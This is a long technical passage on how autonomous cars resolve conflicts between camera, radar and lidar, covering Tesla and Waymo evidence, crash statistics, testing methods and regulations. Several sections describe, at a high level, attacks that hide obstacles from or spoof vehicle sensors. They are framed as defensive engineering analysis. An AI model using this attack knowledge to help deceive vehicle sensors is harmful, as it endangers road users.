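When both channels missed the object, the vehicle with the two-channel Safety Shell crashed every time. The third channel prevented these crashes because the researchers had left it unaffected, so the 0% crash rate is not an estimate of how often three real channels would miss the same object. The researchers note that no method exists to measure how different two channels are.

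The simplified test might also have favoured the checkers. Unless the researchers inserted a fault, each channel accurately predicted how every object it observed would move over the next three seconds, which no real system can do. The researchers warn against applying the results to all driving. The comparison is more useful for showing what happens after a veto, since a car with a second way to continue its journey doesn't have to stop for every phantom object.

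Running several complete driving systems is expensive. In crowded places, each system might also reject the others' paths until the car cannot move. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest that a remote operator could then assess the reported objects, since a stationary car can wait for an answer.

### Complaints about braking for nothing

US records show how often drivers notice unnecessary braking. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating Tesla cars that slowed suddenly under cruise control or other driver assistance. The investigation covered 695,000 cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, found reports for about 25,900 of those cars, or one in 27.

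The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The gentle braking in the example above slows the car by 9 mph in two seconds, which is only slightly milder than the slowdowns that led owners to complain.

NHTSA found no collisions or injuries and judged that the gap to the vehicles behind had not shrunk enough to cause a crash. Tesla updated the software in early 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Publicity also affected the number of complaints, so the decline is not an exact measure of the improvement. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but stated that it had not ruled out a defect.

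These results may not apply to a driverless car. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not come to a complete stop. A driverless car has to recognise for itself that the road is clear.

A complete stop in a motorway lane is much more dangerous. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two crashes in which Teslas stopped on freeways before the impact. According to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops from its reports. Whether the software misread the road or stopped the cars for some other reason is therefore unknown, but the crashes show that a stationary car is not necessarily in a minimal risk condition.

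### Driving on with a degraded camera

Drivers easily notice unnecessary braking, but a car that continues with a failing sensor may seem normal until it hits something. NHTSA is investigating this second problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires an attentive driver. FSD relies on cameras, so it has no radar or lidar reading that could contradict a bad image, and it needs other ways to detect that glare, fog or dust has degraded its view.

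NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla found that a later update to its detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA says limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

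In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The agency has not established a defect, and nine crashes don't show how often the system handles poor visibility correctly.

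In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how much time passes from the first obstruction of the view to its detection, then to the alert, and then to the system's disengagement. Each delay reduces the time a driver has to react. The agency also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The letter also asks whether updates that reduced false braking in poor visibility made the system miss more real hazards, which usually happens when a system requires stronger evidence before braking.

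### Handing over within seconds

Suppose the car in the 150 m example alerts its driver as soon as the conflict arises and holds its speed. A driver who brakes at full force three seconds later stops about 2 m short of the object. One who takes four seconds hits it at 63 km/h. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² while it waits for the driver, the slower driver stops with 22 m to spare. A handover therefore works better if the car starts slowing before the driver responds.

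Drivers need those seconds because they may not know that anything is wrong. In its letter, NHTSA says that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that poor visibility had impaired the system or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency also asks Tesla about advertisements and public statements that could make drivers expect too much of the system. In one post, Tesla claimed that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

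Reliable assistance can also make drivers less vigilant, an effect researchers call automation complacency, according to Digital Trends. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he or she had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, so the crash is weak evidence about the system, but an alert a few seconds before impact cannot help a sleeping driver much.

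Even an alert driver may not be able to settle the conflict. In the running example, a driver who looks up will see the same open road as the camera, while only the radar reports an object. Glare or fog could hide a stopped van from both the driver and the camera. If the driver trusts what they see and overrides the braking, the handover makes a crash more likely. A person helps most when they need to recognise something the software doesn't understand, such as an unusual load on a lorry, and have enough time to think about it.

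### Continuing with the sensors that still work

Stopping immediately is a poor choice in a fast lane or on a railway crossing, as Hanselaar and colleagues point out. The car may need to drive to an exit or a lay-by with one sensor blocked. It can do this more safely by limiting its speed to what the remaining sensors can support. If they reliably detect obstacles up to a distance R, the car can stop in time as long as

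0.5v + v²/12 ≤ R,

with R in metres and v in metres per second, using the same reaction time and braking as before. A range of 40 m allows 69 km/h, and a range of 20 m allows 46 km/h (both illustrative). On a motorway, even these speeds could be dangerous if the traffic behind is much faster, so the car may have to use the hard shoulder.

Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov described a car that had a tree branch caught in its wipers, covering a camera lens, according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*. Electrek (2026) reports that the wipers could not shake the branch off, and that the car used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot. Dolgov added that even a single leaf on a sensor can stop a robot completely.

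The company chose this single example, so it doesn't show how often such drives succeed. A branch over a lens is easier to handle than many conflicts, because the software can identify the blocked camera and stop relying on it. When both sensors in a conflict seem to be working, the car's speed has to be safe whichever one is wrong.

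## Deciding whether to add or remove a sensor

A manufacturer can avoid conflicts between camera and radar by leaving out the radar. Tesla did this in 2021, while most other companies developing driverless cars kept several kinds of sensor. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that the extra sensors make a car less safe.

### The case for cameras alone

Tesla took the opposite view in 2016, when it planned to make radar the primary sensor for Autopilot, as Fortune reported. In April 2021, Musk asked on Twitter, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He answered that vision is much more precise, so it is better to concentrate on vision than to fuse the two (CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Shares A Bit More Detail About Tesla FSD’s Pure Vision*, 2021). In a second post that day, he wrote that radar must improve the signal enough to justify the complexity of integrating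 it (Engadget's *Tesla starts phasing out radar sensors in favor of vision-only Autopilot*, 2021).

Tesla stopped building the Model 3 and Model Y for North America with radar in May 2021, and the Model S and Model X followed in 2022. In August 2025, Musk extended the argument to rivals, writing that "lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention". Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) quotes the post and disputes it.

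Musk's argument is strongest when it is about the arbitration rule, which decides what the car does when its sensors conflict. A car with several sensors and a poor rule can do worse than a car with one good sensor. In the tests of damaged sensors described earlier, for example, the UniBEV network scored lower with a failing lidar than with no lidar at all.

His claim about precision is weaker because it does not hold for distance. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Leaf Jiang, whose company develops 3D camera systems, gives the example of an adult 50 m away and a child 25 m away. If the adult is twice as tall, both look the same height in the image, and software that infers distance from cues such as apparent height can confuse the two.

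Musk has also conceded that the answer depends on how good the radar is. In 2021 he privately told Electrek's editor that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but claimed that no such radar existed. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* (2023) relays a Washington Post report that several Tesla engineers had warned him against removing the radar. According to Krisher (2021), Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) moved to withdraw their top ratings from the cars without radar. They did so within a month of the change, too early for their decisions to reflect crash data.

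### Cost, calibration and training data

Cameras are cheap. Miller estimates in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that in 2019 a Waymo car might have carried over $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's camera system added perhaps $2,000 to a car. The gap has since narrowed. An early automotive lidar cost at least $75,000 in 2007, and by 2020 its maker sold lidars for about $500 in large volumes. Miller cites projections that a full set of sensors, including several lidars, might add $2,000 to $3,000 to a car by 2030. A company that sells a million cars a year would still spend $2 billion to $3 billion annually on sensors.

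An extra sensor also makes the carmaker dependent on its supplier. Volvo dropped lidar from two electric models and had to compensate owners after its supplier, Luminar, became insolvent. Motor24's *Elon Musk usa recuo da Volvo para revalidar aposta da Tesla* reports that Musk treated this as confirmation of his view. But Luminar's insolvency is evidence about the business of making lidars, and doesn't show whether they make a car safer.

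Every added sensor also has to stay aligned with the others. A taxi company can check alignment whenever a car returns to the depot, but a carmaker has to rely on private owners, who may not visit a workshop for years. In the meantime, a radar that has twisted on its bracket, as in the earlier example, will keep placing vans in the wrong lane.

Tesla's most distinctive argument concerns its training data. By 2019, Tesla had collected over a billion miles of data from customers' cars using Autopilot, compared with about 10 million for Waymo. If those cars had different radars, or none, engineers would need enough examples of each sensor combination to train and test a fusion network. They can train a camera-only network on recordings from almost the whole fleet.

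According to IEEE Spectrum, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said the camera-only system, trained on 1.5 petabytes of video, clearly outperformed the earlier system with radar. Tesla had added radar data and human labels to that video, so radar helped train the camera-only system. Kilian Weinberger, a computer vision researcher at Cornell, calls the reasons for dropping radar sensible. But he expects diminishing returns from more data, because no fleet can record unique situations in advance.

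Tesla may not have abandoned radar entirely. Miller reports that Tesla put a high-resolution radar into its newer hardware in late 2023 and fed its data into the driver-assistance network. But *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* quotes NHTSA, which still describes Full Self-Driving as relying "exclusively on vision-based cameras". A radar in the car therefore does not prove that the driving software uses it.

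### The case for several kinds of sensor

In August 2026, Waymo called multiple kinds of sensor "indispensable", citing its experience of more than 200 million driverless miles. That experience shows that a car with cameras, lidar and radar can work at scale, but not that a car with fewer sensors would fail, because Waymo did not drive those miles with fewer sensors.

Waymo has more direct evidence from training its models. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* gives no figures, and notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour Waymo because of its head start. Part of the loss may come from the models not being trained with sensors missing, as it did for BEVFusion.

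In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), Mobileye objects to the usual kind of fusion, in which sensors feed a single model of the surroundings. It argues that these sensors complement each other but are not redundant, because the car depends on all of them together. Mobileye therefore developed one system that drives using only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, and tested them in separate fleets. The company says it can validate each system with tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions. That saving, like Mobileye's voting scheme, depends on how rarely the two systems fail together.

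Mobileye's design reduces the chance that both systems are wrong at once. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. But while anyone can tell when a phone has crashed, a driving system that misses a pedestrian keeps running normally. The car therefore still needs a rule for deciding which system to believe when they disagree, which was Musk's question.

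### When a second sensor makes decisions worse

Decision theory gives a partial answer. Let r be the extra sensor's reading and a the car's action. Then

Σᵣ P(r) · minₐ E[cost of a | r] ≤ minₐ E[cost of a].

The left side is the expected loss if the car chooses the best action for each reading, and the right side is the expected loss if it chooses without the reading. The left side is never larger, because the car could ignore the reading and take the same action every time. Free information therefore cannot increase an ideal decision-maker's expected loss. It helps only if some reading changes the decision, so a radar that never disagreed with the camera would not help.

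The running example shows how a real decider can end up worse off. The table covers a million stretches of road, using the earlier illustrative error rates and treating each miss as equal to 100 needless stops.

| Sensors and rule | Misses | Needless stops | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 50 | 19,980 | 24,980 |
| Camera and radar, brake if either reports | 5 | 29,770 | 30,270 |
| Camera and radar, brake only if both report | 145 | 200 | 14,700 |
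| Same rule, but the radar detects only half of all obstacles | 525 | 200 | 52,700 |

With these figures, an ideal decider brakes only if both sensors report an obstacle, which cuts the harm by 41%. If the designer instead has the car brake when either sensor reports one, the car does worse with the added radar than with the camera alone.

The last row shows the effect of a wrong reliability assumption. The engineers believe that the radar detects 90% of obstacles, but it detects only 50%, and the total harm is more than twice that of the camera alone. An ideal decider given the true figure would ignore this radar and do exactly as well as the camera alone. Under the "both" rule, the radar has to detect at least 79% of obstacles to be worth having.

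Errors with a shared cause also reduce the benefit. If half of the radar's false returns coincided with false alarms from the camera, the total under the "both" rule would rise from 14,700 to about 19,500, which is still below the total for the camera alone.

The benefit in the third row comes entirely from fewer needless stops, and the car misses almost three times as many obstacles. A designer who considers a miss 300 times as bad as a needless stop should instead have the car brake if either sensor reports an obstacle, which gives a total of 31,270, against 34,980 for the camera alone. The radar is worth having in both cases, but only if the braking rule suits how bad the designer considers a miss.

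The car can also use conflict between its sensors as a signal to slow down. Under the harm values assumed in the previous section, slowing gently whenever only one sensor reports an obstacle reduces the total harm from 14,700 to about 9,200. A car with only a yes-or-no camera report lacks this signal.

### Errors that nothing contradicts

Removing the radar removes the conflict but leaves the camera's errors. In the example, the camera misses 50 obstacles with or without a radar. In the car's log, 45 of those misses appear as conflicts that engineers can investigate if the car has a radar, but as empty road if it doesn't. An article in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) makes the same objection to Musk's post, that engineers still have to verify what any single sensor reports.

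A car with eight cameras can compare their images, which might reveal dirt on one lens, but darkness, fog and low sun can affect several cameras at once. In the crashes NHTSA found while reviewing Tesla's responses about poor visibility, Full Self-Driving lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to the agency's report, quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. A radar might have contradicted the camera, but that would have helped only if the software had relied on the radar's reading. *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk said in October 2026 that pets, which are hard to see at night, were limiting Tesla's robotaxi service after dark.

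The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of software ignoring an installed sensor. One of these aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Each had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS, a flight-control function that pushes the nose down when the angle seems too high, used only one at a time. In the 2018 crash, the sensor in use read about 21° higher than the other, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Indonesian investigators concluded that relying on a single sensor had made MCAS vulnerable to a false reading.

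Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5°. It does not need to identify which sensor is wrong, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. A car cannot switch off obstacle detection in the same way, so comparing sensors helps less unless the car can slow down or use another system. The comparison would not have helped on flight 888T, where two frozen sensors agreed.

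### What an attacker has to deceive

If the camera is the only sensor, an attacker can hide an object or create a phantom one by deceiving the camera. The earlier count of sensors to deceive assumed that all were equally hard to deceive. If some are easier than others, there is a security version of Musk's argument. Suppose, for illustration, that deceiving the camera takes 10 units of effort and deceiving the radar takes 3. Under the "both" rule, adding the radar reduces the effort needed to hide an obstacle from 10 to 3, because the attacker can choose the easier target, but raises the effort needed to create a phantom from 10 to 13.

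With three kinds of sensor and a two-out-of-three vote, hiding an object takes as much effort as deceiving the two easiest sensors. If deceiving the lidar takes 8 units of effort, the total is 11, slightly more than for the camera alone. A single object that deceives several sensors, such as the metal-covered boards that hid a parked car from all three, could take much less effort than the sum. The car is also easier to stop, since an attacker may only need to make the sensors disagree.

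### Waymo on the highway

In the same August 2025 post, Musk claimed that sensor conflicts were why "Waymos can't drive on highways". This was false at the time. Electrek pointed out that Waymo had been testing driverless cars on freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, with employees as passengers.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the company began to resume them in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another closed work zone, on US Route 101. The next day, one tried to pass police cars that were slowing the traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

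California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, but continued testing with specialists at the wheel (ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026)). As of mid-November 2026, passengers could not take a Waymo on a freeway, but the reason was different from the one Musk gave. The department said the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and did not mention sensor conflicts in its statement.

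Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that automated cars can identify everything on the road but often fail to understand context. The attempt to pass the police fits that description. Outsiders cannot tell whether the cars failed to detect the barriers in the work zones or detected and misinterpreted them. In May, Waymo had also recalled about 3,800 cars after some drove into flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). Having three kinds of sensor did not prevent the problems in work zones or on flooded roads.

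### What the crash figures can show

In an IIHS study covering about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). This is good evidence that cars with several kinds of sensor can crash less often than people do, but it isn't evidence that the sensors are the reason, because Waymo also uses detailed maps and chooses where its cars operate.

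Tesla's robotaxis had 14 reported crashes in roughly 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or 17.5 per million miles. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* (2026) compares this with one Waymo crash per 98,000 miles, or 10.2 per million. With only 14 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for Tesla's rate is about 10 to 29 per million, which just includes Waymo's rate.

Waymo's rate of 10.2 is also eight times the 1.28 in the IIHS study, probably because federal filings include much less serious contacts. The choice of human benchmark matters just as much. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs, 2026) gives one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one per 200,000 after adjusting for unreported crashes. Tesla's robotaxis appear to crash almost nine times as often as people by the first figure and 3.5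 times as often by the second. Waymo would appear to crash about five times as often by the first and twice as often by the second, although the IIHS study found it much safer.

The roads differ too. Tesla's figures come from Austin, which Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out as the exception to Waymo's good results. Archer (2026) reports in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* that the gap between robotaxis and human drivers is widest in Phoenix. Comparing Tesla in Austin with Waymo in all its cities could therefore make Tesla's cameras look worse than they are.

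The comparison is biased in Tesla's favour because a safety monitor who could stop the car was on board for most of those miles, and nobody can count the crashes that monitors prevented (Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* (2026)). The figures also predate Tesla's Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 without a steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)).

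Raw crash counts are even less useful. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November, but these counts don't account for mileage, and Waymo may simply drive far more than its competitors. Tesla also redacts crash descriptions in its federal filings, so outsiders cannot identify crashes in which the cameras missed something that radar would have detected.

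Comparing Teslas built just before and just after the company removed radar in 2021 would come closer to isolating radar's effect, because the cars were otherwise similar and their owners drove them on the same kinds of road. But Tesla later switched off the radar in the older cars too, so only crashes from before then would be useful.

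## Testing the system and judging the evidence

Crash figures become available only once vehicles are on the road. Before then, a developer has to use tests to show that dangerous sensing failures are rare enough, and an assessor has to decide whether the tests support that claim.

### Why driving alone takes too long

If a system fails λ times per hour on average, the probability that it completes T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT reaches 3. If a fleet has driven T hours without a failure, we can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that its failure rate is below 3/T.

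Weast discusses a target of one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes 30 million hours without such a failure, or about eight years for 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to 47 million hours. Weast asks for only 10 million hours, which gives 63% confidence, and says this equals 30 billion miles at 30 mph. The correct figure is 300 million miles, and Waymo's fleet has driven more than 200 million without a driver. But Waymo has changed its software repeatedly in that time, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

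Werling and colleagues call this problem the "approval trap". Testing parts of the system separately avoids it. Weast would require a camera system and a radar-lidar system to each fail at most once in 10,000 hours. Demonstrating that takes 30,000 hours, about a month for 100 cars driving ten hours a day, and the same cars can test both systems at once. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, a tenth of the target rate. With the 1% of shared failures assumed in the first section, they would fail together about once in a million hours, ten times the target rate.

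### What a thousand encounters can show

In BMW's voting example, described earlier, three sensors miss zero, one and two of 1,000 pedestrians. If the misses are independent, a two-out-of-three vote fails with an estimated probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's miss probability as

p = (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2).

The formula assumes that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the test. More than half of the vote's failures occur because the two weaker sensors miss the same pedestrian. If an engineer tests only the complete car, the same formula gives a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ after about 91,000 faultless stops, which the researchers round to 100,000.

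The true values could be higher than these estimates. For the sensor with no misses, the upper 95% confidence limit is a miss rate of 0.3% of pedestrians, three times its estimate. If all three sensors were at their upper limits, the vote would fail about six times as often as in the example.

Dependence between the sensors could have a larger effect, since a joint miss in one encounter in 10,000 raises the failure probability about tenfold. By the 3/T rule, ruling out a joint miss rate that high takes 30,000 encounters without a joint miss, 30 times as many as in the example. Showing that joint misses are no more common than the 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ expected if the sensors miss independently takes about 270,000 such encounters.

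Counting joint misses takes as much data as testing the complete system, because the vote fails whenever two of the three sensors miss together. Testing the sensors separately therefore saves data only if engineers have some other reason to believe that the sensors miss independently.

### How BMW looks for shared causes

Werling and colleagues at BMW look directly for causes of error that different sensors share. Radar and lidar software, for example, can both have trouble telling a stationary object from its background. The engineers therefore estimate each sensor's performance separately for each hazardous scenario, such as a vehicle that partly blocks the lane.

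For each scenario, specialists list factors that might affect the sensors, such as rain, speed and the angle of the other vehicle. They test combinations of these factors on a track with dummy targets, then use regression to find out which factors matter. Data from customers' cars show how often each combination occurs in ordinary driving, but those cars carry an older generation of sensors, so a new sensor needs its own tests.

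The choice of combinations affects what the tests can find. Werling and colleagues compare two test plans on made-up data with four factors. Changing one factor at a time over 100 runs suggested that the other vehicle's angle had no significant effect on detection distance. Testing all 16 combinations of high and low values, in 96 runs, showed that it did. The first plan missed the effect because it changed the angle only at 8 m/s, where the angle makes no difference in the formula behind the data. At 17 m/s, the angle greatly shortens the detection distance. Sensor faults can interact in the same way, so a car that copes with each fault alone may still fail when two occur together.

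The engineers then draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery, so the car detects the obstacle late when it also needs more room to stop. Suppose it rains 10% of the time and each of two sensors misses 1% of obstacles in rain and 0.1% otherwise. Each sensor misses 0.19% overall, and multiplying the two overall rates gives a joint miss rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the rates within each condition, then weighting the results by how often each condition occurs, gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, about three times as much. BMW uses such a model to simulate many encounters and estimate the risk of injury.

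A factor with a weak effect normally drops out of the analysis, but BMW keeps it if it affects several redundant sensors. The engineers also record the raw sensor data from every track test, so they can run new software on the recordings and inject errors into them, such as a wrong speed estimate.

The method can't find a cause that nobody put on the list. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that no finite set of noisy experiments can prove a factor has zero influence. They chose their example numbers for clarity, so outsiders can't use them to judge the safety of BMW's production system.

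### Seven tests and their pass criteria

Developers can test a system's response to sensor conflict in the order below, which starts with simple faults. They should write down the pass criteria before they see any results, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. The criteria given here are examples.

| Test | Pass criterion | Weakness it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each sensor | The car notices and slows until it can stop within the remaining sensors' range | Hidden reliance on one sensor |
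| Bias one sensor, suddenly and gradually | The car raises an alarm before it touches a lane line | Gates that let false readings take over |
| Delay one sensor | Position errors never exceed the braking margin | Blind trust in timestamps |
| Make each pair fail together | The car slows if both go blind; joint false reports stay below a set rate | Shared causes |
| Vary the priors | No braking decision changes within the range that the data support | Decisions that rest on a guess |
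| Run adaptive attacks | The best attack stays below a set success rate | Defences built only for known attacks |
| Replay logged conflicts | New software handles every old conflict at least as well | Returning faults and wrong priors |

Software copes most easily when a sensor is removed completely, so the team should also test with a damaged sensor, for example by deleting half the lidar's beams. They should check that the car never does worse with the damaged sensor than without it, a check the UniBEV network would have failed.

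The bias test should start at many different moments in a drive. FusionRipper succeeded by waiting until the position filter's estimate was uncertain, and an average over random starting times would hide that weakness. In the delay test, a delay of less than 0.07 s uses up the car's margin at 100 km/h in the running example. Engineers should repeat this test with a false timestamp on the late data, since software can correct for a delay only if it can detect it.

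Three sensors form three pairs, but eight form 28, so the number of joint tests grows quickly. Some of these tests are impossible to pass. For example, if two of three sensors report open road where there is an obstacle, a vehicle that follows the majority will always drive on. The developer then has to show how rarely this happens by accident and how much effort an attacker would need to cause it.

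In the running example, the decision to drive on changes if more than about one stretch in 460 contains an obstacle. If the data only narrow the rate to between one in 300 and one in 2,000, the car fails the prior test, and the team has to collect more data or make the car slow down in such conflicts.

People who did not design the defence should carry out the adaptive attacks, with access to its code and network weights. For example, the defence CARLO stopped about 95% of the phantom objects its designers tried, but at most 8% of the frustum attacks that outsiders tried. Even if 30 attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is still about 10%, and that limit applies only to the kind of attack tested. The attackers should also try attacks meant only to make the car stop.

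Replaying recorded sensor data takes few resources, but the recorded traffic cannot react to what the new software does. If the software brakes a second earlier than the recorded vehicle did, every later image in the recording shows the scene from a position where the vehicle would no longer be.

Simulation can continue past that point, but it has a more serious problem with dependence between sensor failures. Simulators often model each sensor separately. Unless the simulator includes a shared cause, such as spray that affects both camera and lidar, the simulated sensors fail independently. A million simulated hours will then appear to confirm the independence that engineers wanted to test. Teams should therefore run some of the same tests on a track and compare the results with the simulation, checking both how often each sensor misses and how often two miss together. They should also test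 with real sensor noise, because Apollo's weakness to FusionRipper did not show up without it.

### What the standards and regulations require

ISO standards and UN regulations cover parts of this problem. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, while the regulations bind manufacturers in countries that apply them.

| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
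| ISO 21448 | Hazards from the limits of sensing and decision software | 2022 edition |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of machine learning in vehicles | Specification, not a full standard |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering for vehicle electronics | 2021 edition |
| UN Regulation 155 | Management of cyber threats | In force |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems in general | Not yet in force |

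Engineers who follow ISO 26262, an older standard for hardware and software faults, are expected to fix every error they identify. This does not suit sensing, because sensors will always miss some objects. ISO 21448 covers these limits, and developers who follow it study the scenarios that trigger them and keep monitoring after release. The standard also suggests dividing the vehicle's permitted risk among its components, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do so. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that this division has already been made. A developer can therefore follow both standards without learning how often the radar and camera are allowed to miss the same object.

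UN Regulation 155, as reproduced by the Secure Controls Framework, requires manufacturers to design in protection and to detect and respond to possible attacks. Regulation 157 requires them to declare how far the sensors can detect and to plan for conditions that shorten that distance. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157, but not 155, among the rules due for possible amendment in June 2026.

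The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved Regulation 185 that month, together with a parallel Global Technical Regulation. Countries have six months from the treaty notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026) to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It can therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the parallel regulation has no effect in a country until that country brings it into national law. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), last consolidated in March 2026.

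The new UN rules require a car to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle-security company. Manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and present a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on this safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests (session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*).

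This flexibility allows very different designs, including cars without radar or lidar. But it leaves the developer to choose the tests for sensor conflict and the assessor to judge whether they were hard enough. The guidance may eventually help. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a proposal on sensor failures that China submitted in February 2026, and the drafters were still revising the guidance that September.

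### An attack that breaks nothing

Safety and security engineers can both miss an object that deceives a working sensor, because safety engineers usually ask how often a dangerous condition occurs, while security engineers ask how someone could compromise a component.

Regulation 155 defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components" (EUR-Lex). The metal-covered boards that hid a parked car from three sensors did not compromise any component, because all three sensors correctly measured the light and radio waves that reached them. A security team could therefore treat the boards as an unusual scene and leave them to the safety team. But a safety team that uses recorded driving to estimate how often such scenes occur would find no such boards in its data, and might give them a probability near zero.

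Satellite spoofing fits the definition better because the false signal enters an electronic receiver. Even so, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* records that in 2022 the engineering association SAE proposed changes on satellite positioning to Regulation 155.

The same gap could affect incident reports. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers report threats to safety-relevant electronic control units and delete a separate entry for manipulation of the driving system's control channel. If a printed patch made a car fail to detect a pedestrian, a manufacturer that read this wording narrowly might not report it as a security incident.

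A developer can close the gap by giving one team responsibility for every kind of sensor manipulation. That team should assume the attack happens, then measure how often the car crashes and how much effort the attack takes. It also has to approve the car's response, since stopping may satisfy a security requirement but create a worse hazard on a motorway.

### Questions for the developer

An assessor seldom has time to repeat the tests, and so depends on the developer's records. These questions should reveal most of the weak points:

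- In how many encounters did you record all the sensors together, and how often did two miss the same object? Separate miss rates cannot answer this.
- Which shared causes did you look for, and which did you rule out? Ask to see the discarded ones, because a weak influence on every sensor may matter more than a strong influence on one.
- Do the supposedly independent channels share a computer, clock, power supply, map or training data? Julitz and colleagues note that a single control unit can be more reliable, but that several separate units withstand common-cause failures better.
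- Which assumption about hazards or sensor reliability, if it were wrong by a factor of two, would change the decision to brake?
- What does the car do when two sensors disagree and neither reports a fault? The answer should include a speed, a time limit and a place to stop.
- Who attacked the defences, what did they know about them, and what was their best result?
- How cheaply can someone make the car stop, and what happens to the traffic behind it?
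- Who is responsible for an attack that leaves every component working?
- Which software version produced this evidence, and what has changed since?
- What result would have made you delay the release, and when did you write that down?
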